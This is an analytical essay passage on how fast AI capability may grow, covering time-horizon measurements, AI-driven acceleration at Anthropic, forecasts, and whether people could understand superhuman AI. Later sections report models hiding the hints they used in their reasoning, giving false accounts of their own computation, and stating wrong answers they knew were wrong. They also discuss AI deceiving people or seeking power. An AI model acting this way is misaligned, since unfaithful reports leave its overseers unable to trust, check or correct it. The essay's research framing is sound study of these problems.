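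A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do two days of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most real work is messier. The human times are also closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who already knows the project. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

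The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January estimates are 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Shrinking doubling times would fit an explosion, but part of the change comes from the tasks. When METR replaced some tasks and added others, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's own values fit this pattern. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon doubled about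 three and a half times in the nine months from then to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about two and a half times in the next nine months, to Claude Opus 4.5. Progress since 2024 may look faster partly because models were passing through the easier part of the scale.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gave another reason to expect the pace to ease. It attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success. Companies could increase their spending on this very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The analysis forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

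The general trend is harder to explain away. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, though a consistent error in those task times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that the people who did the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

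In November METR published new measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI was weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

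### What a thousand years would require

If the horizon is now 16 hours, reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would require a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, all seven take 4(q⁷ − 1)/(q − 1) months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for seven doublings |
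|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 16 months |
| The same | 28 months |
| 1.2 times | 4.3 years |
| 2 times | 42 years |
| 3.6 times | about 1,000 years |

For the rise to take a thousand years, progress would have to slow so sharply that the seventh doubling alone took more than 700 years. The measurements so far show nothing like that, and no clear sign of any slowing.

The calculation starts at the point where METR said its measurements became unreliable. It also extrapolates task length, which isn't the same as intelligence. An AI that could do a year of well-defined programming might still be unable to decide what was worth programming. Somebody who expects AI to take millennia can still argue that judgement or originality is the real obstacle and hardly improves as task length grows, but they would need separate evidence for that.

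A much lower starting point makes less difference than one might expect. The writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research tasks at OpenAI, AI reaches 80 per cent success only on those that take a person up to about 16 minutes. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year requires 13 doublings. That would take a little over four years if each doubling took four months, and 13 years if each took a year. Stretching the climb to a thousand years would require a gentler slowdown than from a higher starting point. If the first doubling took a year, each later one would have to last about 1.65 times as long as the one before. Forethought's most pessimistic estimate of returns implied a similar slowdown, though for a different measure and with the supply of chips fixed.

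In the top rows of the table, accelerating progress and steady exponential progress reach tasks that take a working year only twelve months apart, so a forecast that AI will soon do very long tasks doesn't have to assume an explosion. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on how AI might speed up its own development. According to the magazine Exame, they wrote that under some tentative extrapolations AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. AI could reach that point with task length doubling steadily every four months.

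### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, it can measure progress even after models have mastered the easier ones. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to the four months used above. This is only a weak check, because the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's results.

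If a fixed number of index points equals a doubling, a steady slope means steady exponential growth. The index started rising faster in 2024, but in an explosion the slope would keep getting steeper, and up to September it hadn't.

How much this counts against an explosion depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so the same gain in points could represent more progress at one level than at another.

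OpenAI has published a measure on which progress has a completely different shape. It tests how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, while GPT-6.2 scores far better. The models of those three years differed enormously in what they could do, because companies were improving the later stages of training. Anyone who looked only at this measure might miss that and conclude that progress had stopped and then exploded. Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text.

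### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Figures for the whole industry might not show an acceleration inside a company that relies heavily on its own AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

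AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress much faster. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the August report, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible.

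METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and seeing test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

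METR's central figures conflict less with Anthropic's September statement than they might seem to, because they are compatible with AI having less than a twofold effect. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times its old speed. AI raises that from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or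 that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Naam adds that Anthropic began behind its competitors, so some of its progress was catching up.

Increased spending could also explain part of the acceleration. METR was confident that the computing power used for training hadn't started to grow faster. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, since companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff.

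Whether the pace has risen once or is still rising matters even more for an explosion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. A few models from a few months are weak evidence that the pace is still rising. A single speed-up followed by steady progress, which wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, would still fit them fairly well.

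Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, almost none of the gain would be reaching the finished models. METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier research in which people had trouble judging how much AI helped them.

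Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question how far METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

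METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next year. It wasn't confident about this, and had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

Only a year earlier, El Louadi (2025) had argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement and that companies were buying progress with ever more spending. He noted that average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025. That is weak evidence of a slowdown, because gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. His claim about self-improvement has held up better, at least if read strictly, because METR found that AI was mostly helping Anthropic's researchers and rarely made important advances alone. But help from AI is enough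 to start the feedback loop, and METR's report suggests that this help now measurably affects the pace of progress.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the company's own research. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models.

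These figures are hard to reconcile with a slow rise. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. The length of task they could complete at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

Naam reads the data differently because he looks at the tasks on which AI is reliable. His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 per cent success already includes an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

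Both readings of OpenAI's data can be right. Suppose that, on METR's curve, an AI's 50 per cent horizon rises from one hour to two while b falls from 1 to two-thirds. Its 80 per cent horizon stays at 15 minutes. The AI completes more of the long tasks but is no more reliable on the short ones.

Which horizon matters more for recursive self-improvement depends on how much time and computing a failed attempt wastes. If failures waste little and are easy to spot, a laboratory can run an agent ten times and keep the one good result. But a 46 per cent success rate isn't very useful if somebody has to spend an afternoon checking each result. Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats METR's horizons as a measure of real research. It is a weaker reason to expect a long delay, since a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. The slower growth since June would matter more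 if it lasted, but four months is too short to establish a trend.

### Forecasts

The METR report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had thought that AI able to take over AI research would most likely arrive around 2030. In November he changed his estimate to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes the group's new forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

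| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all parts of AI research | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
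| Metaculus | A "general AI system", which must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 |

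Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Some of the gaps in the table come from differences in definitions. An AI could do all office work and still fail the second Metaculus test because it couldn't assemble a model car. But the AI that would automate all white-collar work is very similar to the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and the forecasts are still about twenty years apart.

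The dates of the forecasts may explain some of that. The institute's experts and the Metaculus forecasters answered before METR reported on Anthropic, while the AI Futures Project called that report the biggest influence on its new forecasts. That is a lot of weight to put on a report that covers one company and had most of its key evidence removed. Others who read it made smaller changes. thezvi, who also expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

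Nearly all of these forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive. Only the AI Futures Project's two forecasts imply much about takeoff, because its forecasters expect AI that can do AI research to lead quickly to AI that can do almost everything else.

None of the medians is close to a thousand years, but medians don't show how many people expect AI to take centuries. The closest figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The remaining 20 per cent covers every later date and the possibility that it never happens. It is also the median expert's probability, not the share of experts who expect the wait to last into the next century.

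## Whether people could understand systems more capable than themselves

If AI far surpasses human ability, people may or may not be able to understand what it is doing. A common comparison is that such an AI would be to people as people are to dogs, which cannot understand a mortgage however patiently it is explained. Aaronson objected to this comparison in a 2008 blog post, where he also guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away. He could accept most claims about superintelligence as physically possible, but had "real trouble" with the idea that it would be incomprehensible.

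### Aaronson's ceiling

His objection came from the theory of computation. The simplest machines in that theory, finite automata, have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets match in every expression, because deep enough nesting makes it lose count. A Turing machine can, because it has an unlimited tape to write on, and it can do vastly more besides. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can work out anything that any step-by-step procedure can, so there should be no class of machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. Machines past a certain threshold can all simulate one another and differ only in speed and memory.

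In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson suggested that minds have a similar ceiling and that people have already reached it. Someone who thought 10,000 times as fast as everyone else would be very impressive, but others could still understand that person's actions by playing them "in extreme slow motion". In a reply to a reader, he allowed for minds a million times as fast.

Anna Salamon, another reader, pointed out that people need training and something to write on to imitate a Turing machine, and that one could probably condition mice to carry out the steps too, given a device to record the results. Aaronson's argument would then put mice on the human side of the threshold. Aaronson conceded that the analogy between intelligence and computing power was "not all that strong", but he wasn't sure that anyone could teach a rat even to compute XOR reliably (answering yes when exactly one of two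 inputs is yes). He thought people differ from other animals because they can follow an arbitrary program given to them.

That is a real difference between people and mice. But Salamon's hypothetical mice would run the program perfectly without knowing what it was for, and a person following a long enough list of instructions could be in the same position.

Aaronson's view looks less firm in his 2009 dialogue with Yudkowsky. He said there that machines that are to us "as we are to ants" would be compatible with the laws of physics, and that AI might have desires "that we can't even conceive of or understand". The comparison to ants is consistent with his earlier post if he meant a gap in power. The claim about desires is harder to reconcile with that post, unless people could simulate a mind without knowing what it wants.

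Aaronson also described the idea, from a recent workshop, of an AI that would relate to people as people relate to their genes. Genes are far less intelligent than people but still steer their behavior through hunger and sex. If people could steer AI in the same way, they might not need to understand it. Yudkowsky called genes a textbook case of losing control, because people have no drive to copy their DNA and some would happily abandon it.

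### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Aaronson, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch writes that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Claiming that no aid could remove the obstacle means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

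The second step doesn't follow, because an explanation can exist without being available to every mind. Quantum theory is natural, yet chimpanzees can't understand it. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have made a jump to universality. But Rees was questioning whether people are universal in this sense, and as one commenter noted, people can't list the things they are unable to think of.

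In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, Patel asked Deutsch why he expected AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch himself raised the comparison with ants and rejected it. He argued that if a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If the machine has a special component for mathematical insight, he said, engineers could build one that sends the same signals to the rest of a human brain.

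Patel doubted that anyone could expand brains so easily. He also said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a literacy survey couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they wanted to and learned the surrounding culture, because a hardware defect couldn't affect so many people. He guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons.

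If apes count as able to understand quantum theory because somebody could rewire their brains, then "people can understand superintelligence" may be true only of people with rewired brains. A commenter in the forum discussion made a similar point, saying that with enough added hardware, a future version of him might understand anything but couldn't explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't explain the role of group theory in semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. During a takeoff, Deutsch's remedy works only if engineers can improve brains about as fast as AI improves.

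### How long the slow motion would last

Aaronson's ceiling would offer little reassurance if people had to follow every thought of a much faster AI. An hour of thought at 10,000 times human speed equals 10,000 hours of human thought, or about five working years, and a full day equals 120 working years. At a million times human speed, a single hour would take a person 500 working years to retrace.

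People could usually understand a more capable system's results without repeating all the work that produced them, because much of the time spent on hard problems goes into ideas that fail. Andrew Wiles worked for years on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his published proof is a little over a hundred pages long, and other experts can read it in far less time than he took to find it. The time people need to catch up depends more on the length of the finished argument than on how long it took to find. Several people can also share the work of understanding it if its parts are independent.

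Simulating a model by hand would be much slower than the slow motion Aaronson describes. A small language model with eight billion parameters does roughly eight billion multiplications to produce one token. A person who took ten seconds for each multiplication would need about 2,500 years without a break to work out that token, and would still have no idea why the model produced it.

### A step that needs ten items

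Suppose a step in an AI's reasoning depends on ten yes-or-no facts at once, and a person can hold only five in mind. The person can still work through the step on paper, because any rule about ten such facts can be written as a tree of questions, each about a single fact. In any given case, the person can reach the right answer by answering ten questions in turn, without straining working memory. But the full tree has 1,024 endings, and someone who can follow every branch may still not see why the rule is the way it is.

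Chunking helps if the rule has a pattern. For example, if the answer is yes whenever an odd number of the ten facts are true, one short sentence covers all 1,024 combinations. If there is no pattern, even a mind that can hold ten items at once has to look up the answers, as everyone else does. The worrying case is a pattern that, like the detective's eight clues, makes sense only to a mind that takes in all the facts together. People could check such a rule case by case without ever understanding it.

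Better notation can make a difficult idea easy to understand. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations. About twenty years later Oliver Heaviside rewrote it in the four that students learn now, which are much easier to hold in mind. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's ideas could be simplified this way. Even for those that could, people would have to find the right notation before the ideas were out of date.

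### Simulating, verifying and understanding

People simulate a piece of reasoning when they carry out the same steps, and verify it when they establish that each step is valid. They understand it when they can explain why the result holds, predict how it would change under different assumptions, and apply the idea elsewhere. The universality argument shows only that people could simulate the reasoning, given enough time and paper. One commenter on Deutsch said that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function, without getting any closer to understanding it. He added that he understands plenty of things he has never computed.

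Mathematicians can sometimes verify that a result is true without understanding why. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether the numbers from 1 upwards can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes, which a person reading a page a minute would need nearly 200,000 years to finish. A program checked the proof, so mathematicians know that the answer is right, but nobody knows why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

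Proofs by AI can have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need about fourteen years to read them all. People can rely on a result proved in Lean before they understand the proof, as long as somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the intended one. They have to understand the arguments in the other manuscripts before relying on the results.

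A machine-checked proof also requires an exact statement to prove. Mathematical theorems can be stated exactly, but nobody has found an exact way to state that an AI's successor will do what people want. Verification could therefore make it safer to rely on a superintelligence's mathematics than on its advice.

Deutsch himself accepts a test for general intelligence that works only if at least some physicists can follow the AI's explanation. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him it was a general intelligence.

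### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that it is impossible for advanced AI to explain some of its decisions accurately, and for people to understand some of the explanations it could give. He sets a very high standard for both. In a 2020 article for Mind Matters, he defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a "100%-accurate explanation" of certain decisions.

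One of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from data compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Any such method shortens fewer than one in a thousand of the n-digit strings by more than ten digits. If an explanation is a shortened version of the decision process, some processes have no explanation that is both shorter and complete. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy argues that these wouldn't always be the best ones, and that settling for worse decisions could be dangerous too.

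The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't fully support his argument. It applies to typical strings, which are random, and a decision that works in the real world is unlikely to be random. People also don't normally expect a complete explanation. A doctor who says that a drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries has left out nearly all the chemistry, but the patient still understands something useful. However, an AI might leave out the part that matters, and people who don't understand the full process can't easily tell.

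Yampolskiy also suggests, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that every algorithm has a minimum level of intelligence needed to design or understand it, separate from the time and memory needed to run it. This contradicts Deutsch, because it implies that more time and paper won't help somebody below the minimum. Yampolskiy offers this only as a suggestion and develops it less than his other idea. Without a way to measure the minimum, nobody can say whether any algorithm requires more intelligence than humans have.

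The paper also quotes the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who says that if people can't comprehend what AI systems think, they can't sort out the effects of conflicts between the systems' interests and human interests.

### Why speed matters

People often use a technology long before they understand it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. The delay did little harm, because the engines of 1824 still worked on much the same principles as the early ones.

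Suppose researchers need two years to understand a given AI system, and AI capability first doubles in one year. How far behind they fall depends on whether later doublings take more or less time.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | AI's lead when people understand the first system | AI's lead when they understand the system three doublings later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.8 doublings | 1.1 doublings |
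| The same | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| 0.8 times | 2.3 doublings | 6.8 doublings |

With steady growth, people are always two years behind, which is uncomfortable, but the systems they study are still similar to the ones in use. In the bottom row, all the doublings happen within five years, so people would not understand a system built after the third year until the explosion had reached whatever limit stopped it.

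The table optimistically assumes that later systems are no harder to understand than earlier ones. But it also leaves out help from AI, which could shorten the two years. If AI sped up the study of AI as much as it sped up everything else, the lead wouldn't grow. Even then, people would have to absorb the findings at human speed and trust an AI they might not understand either.

### Shah's argument for gradual growth

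Rohin Shah gave a more hopeful answer in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated very roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from people who worry about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI capability to grow gradually, so AI would fail in small ways before it could fail catastrophically, and researchers would notice and correct the causes.

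Shah also expected AI to become easier to understand as it got more powerful. A system that learns only one narrow task can use odd cues that happen to work for that task. He joked about image classifiers with a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that learns from a much wider range of situations needs concepts that work across all of them, and people already use many of these, such as objects, three-dimensional space, causes, wanting and deception. He imagined researchers looking inside a network and finding a neuron that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive another.

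Shah's interviewers raised several objections. Robert Long asked why AI wouldn't go past human concepts to better ones. Shah thought it eventually would, but only after passing through something like the human ones, though he admitted this was mostly intuition. Long also noted that people could understand a system and still misuse it or let it do harm. Asya Bergal suggested that researchers might miss a failure, or that competition might push companies to release more powerful systems despite one. Shah replied that he would be very surprised if AI deceived people catastrophically without anyone having caught an earlier attempt. He also thought fear of extinction would restrain companies, since the people running them would die too.

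Shah wanted to know what to do about AI perhaps ten times as intelligent as people, and then to ask those systems for help with the next stage. He didn't claim that people could understand AI at every level. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he thought the comparison with ants would be "basically right". He put the chance of disaster in that case at around 70 per cent, though he had little confidence in the figure. The argument for human-like concepts is therefore much weaker in an explosion, because AI could pass through the stage where people understand it before anyone had time to study it.

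### What researchers can read inside current models

Shah's prediction about concepts has held up fairly well. By 2024 Anthropic's researchers had found patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to millions of recognisable concepts, including several related to deception. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated its concept of Texas. When the researchers replaced this with its concept of California, it answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, it picked the rhyme before it began the second line. It also used some of the same internal concepts in different languages, and the proportion it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. This difference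 is close to what Shah expected, though comparing two models doesn't establish a trend.

In a less reassuring example, the model added 36 and 59 by running two processes in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. People can understand the real method once someone has found it, but asking the model would not have revealed it.

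The same problem affects the written reasoning of newer models, which seems to offer a record that people could study at their own pace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time. In experiments in 2026, Gong found the opposite kind of mismatch, in which models computed the right answer internally and then gave a wrong one.

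Chess allows a rare test with a system that is already superhuman. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that didn't appear in human games and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then solved more of the puzzles that depended on those concepts. This supports Aaronson and Deutsch, since it shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas. But the researchers had kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people would never learn. We also can't infer much about other people from four of the world's best players.

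None of these studies comes near a complete account of a model. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Anthropic said that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At that rate, about ten words an hour, a person would need half a working year to understand 10,000 words of reasoning, which a model can write in a few minutes. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, where Shah now works, said it had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering models because progress had been disappointing, and had turned to narrower problems.

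Narrower tools may be enough for some purposes. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body, and a reliable detector for lying would be valuable even if researchers didn't understand the rest of the model. But a detector that works on today's models might fail on later ones that represent lying differently, so researchers would have to spend time retesting it on each generation.

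In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He hoped eventually for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reliably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He noted that researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion. He bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

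By his dates, interpretability would probably come too late unless its researchers sped up or AI developers slowed down. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in its models by 2027, which is less demanding than the full scan. Since he wrote, METR has concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Unless interpretability research has sped up by as much, the gap he worried about has grown.
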